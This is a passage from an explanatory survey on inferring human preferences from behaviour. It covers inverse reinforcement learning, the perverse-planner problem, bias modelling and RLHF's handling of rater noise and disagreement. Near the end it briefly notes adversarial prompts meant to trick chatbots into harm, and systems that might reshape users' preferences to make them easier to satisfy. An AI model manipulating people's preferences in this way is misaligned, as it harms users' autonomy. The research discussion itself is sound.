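An agent could narrow somebody's choices even if it had an exact model of her tastes. Suppose she would choose a comedy on 70% of evenings and a documentary on the rest. The best guess for any one evening is a comedy, so an agent that always acts on its best guess never picks a documentary. If it later retrains on her viewing record, which contains only comedies, it will predict comedies with more confidence. Its model is then stable in Perdomo's sense, and its predictions of what she watches are always right, although she would still choose a documentary on 30% of evenings. An agent that picked documentaries 30% of the time would preserve the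 variety but often pick the wrong evenings.

Matz and her colleagues also found that the agents generally did not preserve differences between people, which would have been possible even if everyone's choices became more conventional. People whose own choices were unusual or varied were mostly no more likely than others to get unusual or varied choices from their personalised agents.

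## Can preferences be inferred from imperfect choices?

An AI agent that acts for someone needs information about what that person wants, which a good forecast of their choices may not provide. For example, an agent that shops for a smoker has to work out whether the smoker enjoys smoking or keeps failing to quit.

### From behaviour to a reward function

AI researchers usually represent what somebody wants with a *reward function*, a formula that scores each action in each situation. In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, programmers supply the formula and a computer learns by trial and error to earn a high total score. This works for chess, where a win can score 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. But nobody knows what formula to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026).

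*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function that behaviour serves. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

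Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even if the person always acts in her own best interests. For example, a function that scores every action zero fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another. They suggested choosing a function under which the observed behaviour does much better than the alternatives.

A wrong reward function can fit a person's past choices but mispredict new ones when circumstances change. Suppose a woman turns left at a fork on 90% of her walks because there is a bakery that way. One reward function assigns a score to reaching the bakery. Another assigns scores only to the turns, with ln 0.9 (−0.11) for left and ln 0.1 (−2.30) for right. Under the logit choice rule with a sensitivity of 1, the second function also predicts that she turns left 90% of the time. Rawat and Rust point out that setting each reward to the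 logarithm of the choice probability fits any behaviour perfectly. But if the bakery moves to the right-hand street, the second function still predicts that she will turn left 90% of the time.

In 2021 Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can identify a person's reward function, apart from an added constant, from their behaviour in two sufficiently different environments. The proof assumes that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices.

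### Telling tastes from mistakes

Researchers who infer preferences from choices usually assume that people choose well, apart from some random noise. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the three most common assumptions: that the person always takes the best action, that she follows the logit rule, or that she maximises her reward while keeping her actions as random as she can. None of these allows for systematic mistakes.

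In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. An observer who assumed they were skilled would infer that they were aiming for the spot where they crashed.

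The observer therefore has to infer two things from one record of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call them the reward function R and the *planner* p. The planner is whatever turns the person's rewards into actions, including her skills, biases and blunders. Together they produce the *policy* π, a complete list of what she does in every situation:

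p(R) = π.

The observer sees only π. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are.

### The cake eater

Suppose a woman eats cake whenever somebody offers it. The obvious explanation is that she likes cake and is competent at getting what she likes, but she would act the same way if she hated cake and always chose the option she liked least.

| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for refusing | How she chooses |
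|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake and is competent | 1 | −1 | Takes the highest reward |
| She hates cake and is perverse | −1 | 1 | Takes the lowest reward |
| She doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Eats cake whatever the rewards are |

The second explanation is available for any behaviour. Define the perverse planner −p as one that reverses the sign of every reward and then acts as p would, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If we give it the reversed reward function, the two reversals cancel:

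−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Watching a person in more situations doesn't show whether she chooses what she likes or what she dislikes. If she eats cake when she is hungry but refuses it when she is full, she could be choosing what she likes and no longer find cake appealing, or she could be choosing what she dislikes and enjoy cake only when she is full.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is more general. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This follows directly because a planner like the one in the table's last row ignores rewards and produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any preference.

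This matters to anyone acting for her. Suppose an assistant must decide whether to order her a cake, where the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If he always orders it, he could lose the full 1, but if he tosses a coin, he loses 0.5 on average whether she likes cake or hates it. No other strategy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a general version of this result from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever an agent does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

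Different preferences can often explain the same behavior. A man who never phones his brother may not care about him, or he may care and keep putting off the call.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

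1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can be used to generate it, by running one on the other. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into a pair. The planner is "do what this program says", and every reward is zero. This empty explanation is nearly as short as any explanation can be.
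3. A few minus signs turn the sensible pair into its perverse opposite, so those two are about equally long.
4. The sensible pair is much longer than the shortest one, because it has to specify which of the person's habits are mistakes, and how large each mistake is.

The first three steps assume that the observer knows the whole policy, and that the programming language can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few characters. A program's length depends on the language, so someone could design a language in which the true explanation of a person is a single character. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

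Armstrong and Mindermann offer the fourth step only as a conjecture. One of their reasons for it is that a sensible explanation needs a lot of detail. For example, when people think of the last digits of their social security number before bidding for goods, the digits influence their bids, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to include how much of each bid is a mistake. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures.

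The conjecture could be wrong. A person's behaviour comes from her brain, and the shortest program that produces it might work by describing her actual goals and how she pursues them. The empty explanation would then be slightly longer than the true one. Showing that the true explanation is complicated wouldn't establish the conjecture, since every other explanation may be at least as complicated. The same kind of argument as the one for the conjecture would also imply that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial state, since "everything happens as it happens" is also a short addition to a record of events.

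The perverse opposite in the third step is harder to dismiss. In the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so if the minus signs took ten bits, the perverse cake eater would be about 1,000 times less likely than the competent one. But which explanation needs the extra bits depends on the programming language. A language with a short command for finding the smallest number and none for the largest would favour the perverse explanation. We could rule that language out because we already believe that people mostly pursue what they like, but then that belief, rather than simplicity, would be our reason for rejecting the perverse explanation.

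### Perfect prediction is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can predict everything the person will do. Even a model that reached the noise ceiling for every choice, or a future version of Centaur whose predictions were always correct, would therefore not be enough to determine her preferences. The competent and the perverse cake eater make the same choices in every situation, so no test of predictions can distinguish them.

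Skalse and Abate note that a wrong reward function is harmless in *imitation learning*, where the aim is only to copy somebody, as long as it helps the machine reproduce the behaviour. It does matter if the machine is supposed to do better than the person, or to act for her in situations she has never faced. A machine that copies the Lunar Lander players will crash as they did, so to land on the pad it has to treat their crashes as mistakes.

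The difference between what people want and what they choose matters even more if the machine can influence them. Suppose an aggressive advertisement makes people buy a product. They may have wanted the product, or the advertisement may have overridden their judgement. Both explanations fit the sales figures, so a system that treats every purchase as evidence of a preference will count the advertisement as a success.

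Information about how a person reaches her choices may help when the choices alone don't reveal her preferences. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and have concluded from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. If we could see that she reasoned only from the cards, we would know that she wanted the money.

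A perfect brain scan might provide this kind of evidence, but somebody would still have to work out which pattern of activity represents "cards" and which represents "wanting to win". If people partly construct their preferences when asked, there may also be no reward function to find.

### Which wrong assumptions do harm?

In practice, observers always assume something about the planner, and the assumption is always somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate worked out when this is tolerable. Suppose the person turns rewards into behaviour by a rule g, while the observer assumes a rule f. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward function R′ that explains what the person does:

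f(R′) = g(R).

The wrong assumption does no harm if R′ always ranks policies in the same order as the true R. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)),

where t changes the rewards without changing the ranking, for example by doubling them all. In other words, the person may differ from the observer's model as long as she acts as the model would with an equivalent set of rewards.

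An observer who guesses a person's sensitivity in the logit rule wrongly can still infer the right order of her preferences, because her choices depend only on sensitivity multiplied by value. If her sensitivity is 0.3 and the observer assumes 1, every inferred reward is 0.3 times its true size. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact to show that rewards learned from such a person work about as well in new environments as the person's own behaviour does.

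The test fails if her sensitivity varies. Suppose she values tea over coffee by 2 and an aisle seat over a window seat by 3, but books her flights late at night, when her sensitivity falls from 1 to 1/3. She then chooses tea 88% of the time and the aisle seat only 73% of the time. An observer who assumes a sensitivity of 1 for both choices infers a difference of 2 for the drinks and 1 for the seats. An agent that used these estimates and could satisfy only one of her preferences would get her tea, even though she cares more about the aisle seat.

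Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild mistakes in the assumed model can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. Misjudging a person's impatience can have this effect. Suppose a man is indifferent between a treat today and better health in five years, and each month's delay reduces the weight he gives a reward by 5%. He must value the health about 22 times as much as the treat, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times is about 1/22. An observer who assumes a reduction of 1% a month will infer that he values it only about 1.8 times as much.

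Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they begin with a similar warning. They prove that for any set of observed actions and any model of people, there could be a person who fits the model almost exactly but whose inferred rewards are badly wrong. This person is contrived, however, because her behaviour departs from the model only in the actions that the observer happened to record.

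They then rule out such cases by assuming that people's choices respond smoothly to their rewards. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made somebody less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make her more likely to choose vanilla again. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error of the model,

where c is larger when choices depend more sharply on rewards. The error of the model is the average gap between the predicted and actual choice probabilities, on a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A better model of people then guarantees a smaller maximum error in their inferred rewards.

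The guarantee can be very weak for people who look far ahead. For errors about impatience, Hong and colleagues' limit on the model's error is proportional to

|γ′ − γ| / ((1 − γ′)(1 − γ)),

where γ is the share of a reward's weight that remains after one step of delay, and γ′ is the observer's guess. With 0.95 and 0.99, as in the health example, this is 80. With 0.50 and 0.54, which are equally far apart, it is only 0.17. So the guarantee doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's warning, because a limit can shrink in proportion to the error and still be too large to be useful.

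Hong and colleagues also tested their result with the Lunar Lander data. They trained a program to imitate the ten players' pooled play, then gave the observer a series of models that mixed this imitation with near-perfect play. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the observer inferred the landing pad's location. This is encouraging, but the observer had only one number to infer, and all the wrong models were partly right by design.

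More data can't correct a wrong assumption about how a person turns preferences into choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) offers a simpler way to estimate rewards and calculates how large the errors can be with limited data, but only for people who follow the assumed model. For anyone else, the method still gives a definite answer, but it may not be the person's own reward function, even though enough data would make the observer very sure of it.

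### Mistakes that reveal preferences

Mistakes can also help an observer who understands them infer preferences. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as impatience, optimism and random noise. For seven of the eight, an observer who knew about the irrationality could, at some degree of it, infer the simulated person's rewards more accurately than if that person were perfectly rational.

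In one simulation, an observer tries to infer a driver's preferences from what she does when stuck behind a slower car. A driver who plans far ahead merges into the next lane whether or not she cares much about speed, so the observer can't infer this preference from her behaviour. A short-sighted driver merges if she cares little about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake if she cares a lot. Given four possible sets of preferences, the observer typically gave the true set a probability of about 50% after watching the most short-sighted driver, but only 25%, which is no better than guessing, after watching the most far-sighted one.

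Random errors can also reveal how strong a preference is. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and never makes mistakes will always pick tea, whether her preference is slight or strong. If she follows the logit rule instead, she might pick tea 60% of the time when her preference is slight and 99% of the time when it is strong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* excludes perfectly consistent people from its analysis because their rewards can't be identified in this way.

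But an observer that misunderstands people's mistakes can do worse than one that ignores their behaviour altogether. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat systematically irrational people as merely noisy, its conclusions were sometimes less accurate than its initial guesses. For instance, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because she hadn't looked far enough ahead to consider a larger one further away. The observer concluded that the larger reward couldn't be worth much more to her. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right kind of irrationality did better than one that assumed noise, even if it got the strength of the irrationality wrong.

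All of these people were simulated, so the researchers could compare each inference with the truth. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for real people's preferences, because any list of true rewards would itself rest on assumptions about how people choose or report their preferences.

### Deciding what counts as an error

One response to Armstrong and Mindermann is to state which mistakes people make. In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman wrote a program that infers preferences together with specific biases and false beliefs. In one of their examples, someone on the way to a vegetarian café goes into a doughnut shop.

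The program can explain this by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the present value of a reward is

reward / (1 + k × delay).

Suppose the doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café meal 10, k is 1, and we measure delay in units of ten minutes. At home, the doughnut is 20 minutes away and the café 30, so their values are 2 and 2.5, and she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café meal, still ten minutes away, is worth 5, so she buys the doughnut. An observer who allows only for random noise will conclude that she likes doughnuts more. The program can also infer that she gave in to temptation, especially if on other days she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. When Evans and his colleagues showed people similar behaviour, they often explained it by temptation too.

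The formula describes how her preference changes on the way, but it doesn't determine which preference is the real one. The program treats the meal's value of 10 as what she wants and the discounting as a bias. Someone else could argue that she knows best what she wants when the doughnut is in front of her. Armstrong and Mindermann call a premise of this kind a *normative assumption*, because it can't come from observation alone. They accept that people need such assumptions to understand each other, and they hope that a few will be enough to infer the rest from data.

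### Learning the biases from data

Listing every human bias by hand would take a very long time. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn people's biases from simulated behaviour. In one version of their method, the network was given some tasks with known rewards. It could learn from these how the person turns rewards into actions, then use that to infer the unknown rewards in other tasks. The other version had no tasks with known rewards, and started by assuming that the person was close to rational.

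According to Chan and colleagues, the method had only a very limited advantage over assuming noise, which Shah's team blamed on the neural network being less reliable than exact calculation. Hong and colleagues say Shah's team found it difficult to learn biases without prior knowledge.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses tasks with known rewards, but it trains a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of the person. Researchers don't have to describe how people err, but someone must still specify the rewards in the training tasks.

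In some tasks, it is easy to know what people want. Experimenters told the players in Lunar Lander to reach the landing pad, so an observer can identify their mistakes. To infer preferences from choices of a career or a meal, where nobody has given people a goal, the observer has to assume that they make the same kinds of mistakes. That assumption is doubtful, since even people's caution varies from task to task.

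### Asking people

The most obvious way to find out whether someone likes cake is to ask her. People can also identify their own mistakes, for example by saying that they clicked the wrong button or wish they could stop smoking. In the Dutch fertility competition, people's stated plans improved forecasts considerably, so their answers contained information about what they wanted.

The theorem also applies to speech, because speaking is a kind of behaviour. A perverse cake eater who hates cake might also say she loves it. To learn from her answer, we have to assume that people usually know what they want and tell the truth about it. This is much easier to believe than most assumptions about planners, but it isn't always true. The people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected were sincere but mistaken.

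People's opinions of their own rationality are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a famous pair of gambles in which people's common choices violate expected utility theory. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument. An observer who relied on the judgement of those who changed their minds would have inferred different preferences before and after they read it.

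### Welfare without consistent preferences

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is good for people without first working out their true preferences. They separate the options from the *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that affect the choice but shouldn't affect its value, such as the order in which the options are listed. They call option x *unambiguously* better for a person than option y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

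Suppose a woman picks fruit over cake when she orders a day ahead, but cake over fruit when both are in front of her. Neither is unambiguously better for her. If she never picks stale bread when fruit or cake is available, both are better for her than the bread. An agent could then refuse to serve her the bread without judging whether fruit or cake is better for her.

The rule also prevents circular rankings. Suppose she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A when offered two at a time. When offered all three, she has to pick one, perhaps A. She has then picked A when C was available, so C isn't unambiguously better than A.

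Bernheim and Rangel avoid the perverse cake eater by treating what people choose as the measure of what is good for them. That is a normative assumption, so it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. Bernheim and Rangel also allow economists to exclude choices people made under a misunderstanding, but identifying those choices requires evidence about how people understood their options.

Random variation causes a more practical difficulty. People in the Berlin experiment often changed their choices when they faced the same gambles again, so for many pairs neither gamble was unambiguously better. The strict rule can fail even when the right answer is obvious. If someone sometimes takes a sure 44 when she could have had 45, then under the rule 45 is not unambiguously better for her. An economist could exclude her choices of 44 as mistakes, but only by assuming in advance that she prefers more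 money.

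## What do AI systems trained on human comparisons learn from noise and disagreement?

Companies that train chatbots infer preferences from choices on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a language model to write more answers like the ones people pick. Like most research on inferring preferences, RLHF assumes that people follow the logit rule. But the comparisons come from many people, so developers have to deal with disagreement as well as error.

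### From comparisons to a chatbot

After its initial training, a language model reproduces the patterns in its training text, including the harmful ones. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes how developers change this in four steps:

1. People called raters or annotators compare answers on a criterion such as helpfulness.
2. If several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgements, for example by majority vote.
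3. The developer uses the results to fit a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score.
4. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score well.

In the third step, the loss for one comparison is

−ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) ),

where r is the score. This is the score that Binz and colleagues used for Centaur, applied to the logit rule's probability. If a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and these are the only answers, the average loss is lowest when

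r(A) − r(B) = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

If 70% prefer A, its score is 0.85 higher.

In the fourth step, developers usually maximise the average score minus λ times a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty discourages odd text that happens to score well. If the original model was equally likely to write A and B, the trained model writes them with odds of

(p / (1 − p))^(1/λ) to 1.

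When λ is 1, the model writes A 70% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred A. Lowering λ to 0.25 raises that to 97%, although 30% of raters preferred B. *Direct preference optimisation*, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model but optimises the same objective.

### Careless raters and real disagreement

The loss depends on the raters only through p, the probability that they choose A over B. Suppose everyone thinks A is better, but raters click at random on 60% of comparisons. A then wins 70% of the time. It also wins 70% of the time if raters are careful but 30% of them really prefer B. The fitted scores are the same in both cases, but a chatbot should give A to everyone in the first case and only to those who prefer it in the second.

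*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity, the instructions she received and random errors of judgement.

Purely random errors are the less harmful kind. If raters pick the wrong answer with probability e, the share choosing A becomes

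p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e,

which stays above 50% if p was above 50% and e is below it. With 10% errors, a share of 80% falls to 74%, and the difference in scores falls from 1.39 to 1.05. The scores move closer together but keep their order.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this by randomly swapping labels in a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. Swapping 10% of them lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But swapping about 16% of labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information, picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than picking at random. The scores of the picked answers still rose as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think the selection was working.

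Errors on close calls did more damage than errors on clear ones. Swapping the preferences in the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those in the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This test is harsher than real carelessness, because people who can't tell two answers apart should still pick the better one about half the time.

### How often do raters agree?

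The oldest figures in the table below come from OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's public comparisons, both from 2022. *TaP* (2025) had people judge answers to 300 prompts, and *AttuneBench* (2026) had three people judge replies in emotional conversations. Wu asked 50 people to rejudge pairs from Anthropic's set. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured retest agreement by asking ten people to repeat their comparisons after three days.

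| Data | Year | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Raters with each other | About 73% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 2022 | Researchers with raters | 63% |
| *TaP* | 2025 | Raters with each other | Nearly 80% |
| *AttuneBench* | 2026 | Raters with each other | 58% |
| Wu | 2026 | New raters with the 2022 labels | 56% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 2026 | Raters with themselves | 68% |

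If we ignore ties, a retest agreement of 68% means that the best possible model would predict between 68% and 80% of these raters' choices. Raters repeated 74% of their choices when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on the strong preferences, which probably makes the models look more accurate than they would be on all comparisons.

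The rows come from different tasks, so subtracting one from another wouldn't show how much of the disagreement is real. Measuring that would require a data set in which the same people judge the same pairs twice.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where one person rated similar content more than once. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale for 20% of such pairs in one data set and 36% in another. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings don't express a preference at all, so developers should check for this before deciding how to combine ratings.

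They also found that the more consistent half of raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. However, a rater who scores every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so raters who score near the top of the scale may explain part of this link.

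Raters may not notice when their choice is recorded wrongly. Wu asked people why they had chosen an answer, but secretly swapped in the one they had rejected. They missed 91% of the swaps, much like the people in the experiment with photographs of faces.

Low agreement among raters isn't always a flaw. Coyne distinguishes raters who apply the developer's standards, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide because they represent the public. Disagreement suggests that some raters have misread the policy when their job is to apply a company's policy, but it may be an accurate result when they represent the public.

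### A vote by average rank

Unlike random errors, real disagreement can change the order of the scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule based on average rank. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative.

The reason is that at the lowest loss, the wins that the reward model predicts for each answer must add up to its actual wins:

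sum over b of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = sum over b of p(a over b).

If we count each answer as winning half the time against itself, the left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

Suppose a chatbot can reply to a cooking question with a full recipe, a short recipe, or a short recipe with a step missing. Sixty per cent of raters rank them in that order. The other 40 per cent dislike long answers so much that they rank the short recipe first, the faulty one second and the full one last.

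| Answer | Preferred to full | Preferred to short | Preferred to faulty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Short | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Faulty | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The short recipe scores highest, although 60% of raters prefer the full one to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, in which an option can lose even if it beats every other one head to head. If the developer had left out the faulty recipe, the full one would have won. The winner can therefore depend on which bad answers the developer includes.

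The result is not obviously unfair, since nobody ranks the short recipe last. But it gives raters a reason to lie, because the full recipe would win if the 60% claimed to prefer the faulty recipe to the short one.

### When 51% outvote 49%

Suppose people ask a chatbot about a painkiller. Answer A leaves out a warning about combining it with another drug, and answer B includes the warning. Fifty-one per cent of users don't take the other drug and slightly prefer the shorter answer, which is worth 1 more to them than B. The other 49% do take it, and A is worth 100 less to them because it could seriously harm them. On average, A is worse by

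0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1 = 48.5.

If all raters pick the answer that is better for themselves, A wins 51% of comparisons and scores 0.04 higher. With λ at 0.01, that small lead is enough to make the chatbot leave out the warning 98% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example about college advice. Most of a chatbot's users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less, although poorer students badly need to know about them. The researchers also prove that no method can always work out from comparisons alone which answer is best on average, even with unlimited data. In the painkiller example, the votes would be the same if the 49% lost only 0.1 from A.

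Randomness in people's choices can protect a minority with strong preferences. If everyone follows the logit rule with a sensitivity of 1, the 51% choose A only 73% of the time because they prefer it only mildly, while the 49% almost never choose it. A then wins 37% of comparisons, and the chatbot learns to include the warning. When sensitivity rises above about 3.9, the 51% choose A so consistently that it wins most comparisons again.

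### How much worse can the result be?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly such methods can do. They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and follows the logit rule with the same sensitivity θ. A method's *distortion* is

best achievable average value / average value the method achieves,

in the worst possible case. A distortion of 2 means that users could get half as much value as they might have had.

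If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (θ/2) · (1 + e^(−θ)) / (1 − e^(−θ)).

The logistic curve flattens out for strong preferences, so they add fewer votes than their strength would justify. Suppose θ is 5, and 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everybody else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every answer, including the special one, then wins about half of its comparisons, even though the special answer's average value is about 2.5 times as high as that of the others.

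When the trained model may move as far as it likes from the original one, the distortion of RLHF is at most D².

| Sensitivity | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee (D) | Upper limit for RLHF (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original. Gölz and colleagues show that under this constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with θ, and that it has no limit for some ways of selecting pairs. The reward model fits the pairs that raters see most often and fits rarer ones less accurately as a result. If the original model rarely writes the answers in the common pairs, the trained model has to choose between answers with unreliable scores.

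These are worst cases, and they don't measure how much value current chatbots lose. A chatbot could also serve people well on average but serve one group badly, a problem that *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines.

### What each remedy gives up

Researchers have proposed several ways to handle disagreement better. The table compares four of them, using the painkiller example with raters who always choose what is better for themselves.

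| Remedy | What the developer gives up | Result in the painkiller example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models that output a distribution | Some popular answers, if the system avoids divisive ones | May show that A is divisive, but not how harmful it is |
| Personalised reward models | Privacy, and the benefit of pooling everyone's data | Each user gets the answer that suits them, if the system knows enough about them |
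| Nash learning | A fixed score for each answer | Still chooses A |
| Assistance games | Speed and some of the user's time | The system can ask whether the user takes the other drug |

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed the distributional approach, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. They tested it in 2023 on Anthropic's comparisons, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One of their distributional models did so 32% of the time when they used its average scores, but only 13% when they used the bottom of each answer's range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from scoring divisive answers cautiously, and this caution can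 also rule out a good answer that a few people dislike.

In 2025 Daniel Halpern and colleagues proposed training a set of reward models instead of just one. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, about 70% of the models should score A higher. This preserves the disagreement, but somebody still has to decide which model to use for which person.

Personalised reward models make that decision by learning from each user's own choices. In 2025 Michael Ryan and colleagues had a language model write a short profile of each user from their earlier choices. The profiles made a language model 4.4% more accurate at predicting which answers users of a chatbot comparison site preferred. We would expect a small gain if people repeat only about two-thirds of their choices, since we can learn little about anyone from a few noisy comparisons. Personalisation also doesn't protect other people, because a user may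 prefer an answer that helps him harm somebody else.

Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced *Nash learning from human feedback*, which searches for a way of answering, possibly a random mix of answers, that raters would prefer at least half the time to the output of any other allowed model. It does this without ranking answers. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds D, however the developer selects the pairs and however close the model must stay to the original. But D keeps growing as people choose more consistently, so the method doesn't help in the painkiller example.

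Stuart Russell proposes that an AI system should stay uncertain about what people want and treat their choices as evidence. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues described this as a game, now called an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences but only the person knows them.

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that a flight is worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Booking it is worth 2 on average. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will refuse the flight if it is bad for her. If her answer is right only 80% of the time, asking is worth

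0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4.

If a person is 60% reliable, asking them is worth no more than booking the flight straight away. A machine that models people as unreliable therefore has less reason to consult them, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it can't learn how reliable they are from their behaviour alone.

Assistance games are also computationally hard to solve, but in 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues used one to train an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told the design. People who used it needed fewer actions to finish. This is encouraging, but each assistant served one person with one definite goal, so the test doesn't show how such a system should weigh the interests of people who disagree.

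### Are preferences the wrong target?

All these remedies try to satisfy preferences better. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that developers should instead make AI systems follow norms that suit their role, as we expect of a doctor or a librarian, and that the people affected should agree on those norms.

They argue that a rater who decides which answer follows the instructions better is applying a standard rather than saying what she wants for herself, so her choice is evidence about the standard. On this view, RLHF already trains chatbots to meet norms, and developers describe it wrongly. The difference matters when developers combine judgements. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, that is good evidence that they would enjoy it, but not that the chatbot ought to do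 it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences change, depend on context and partly come from other people. A system could aim for what a person would want if she were better informed, which they accept as a partial solution. But this doesn't help when her values change for reasons other than new information, for example when she adapts to an oppressive situation. A system that aims to satisfy her current preferences might also learn to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about systems that get people to comply by shaping what they want.

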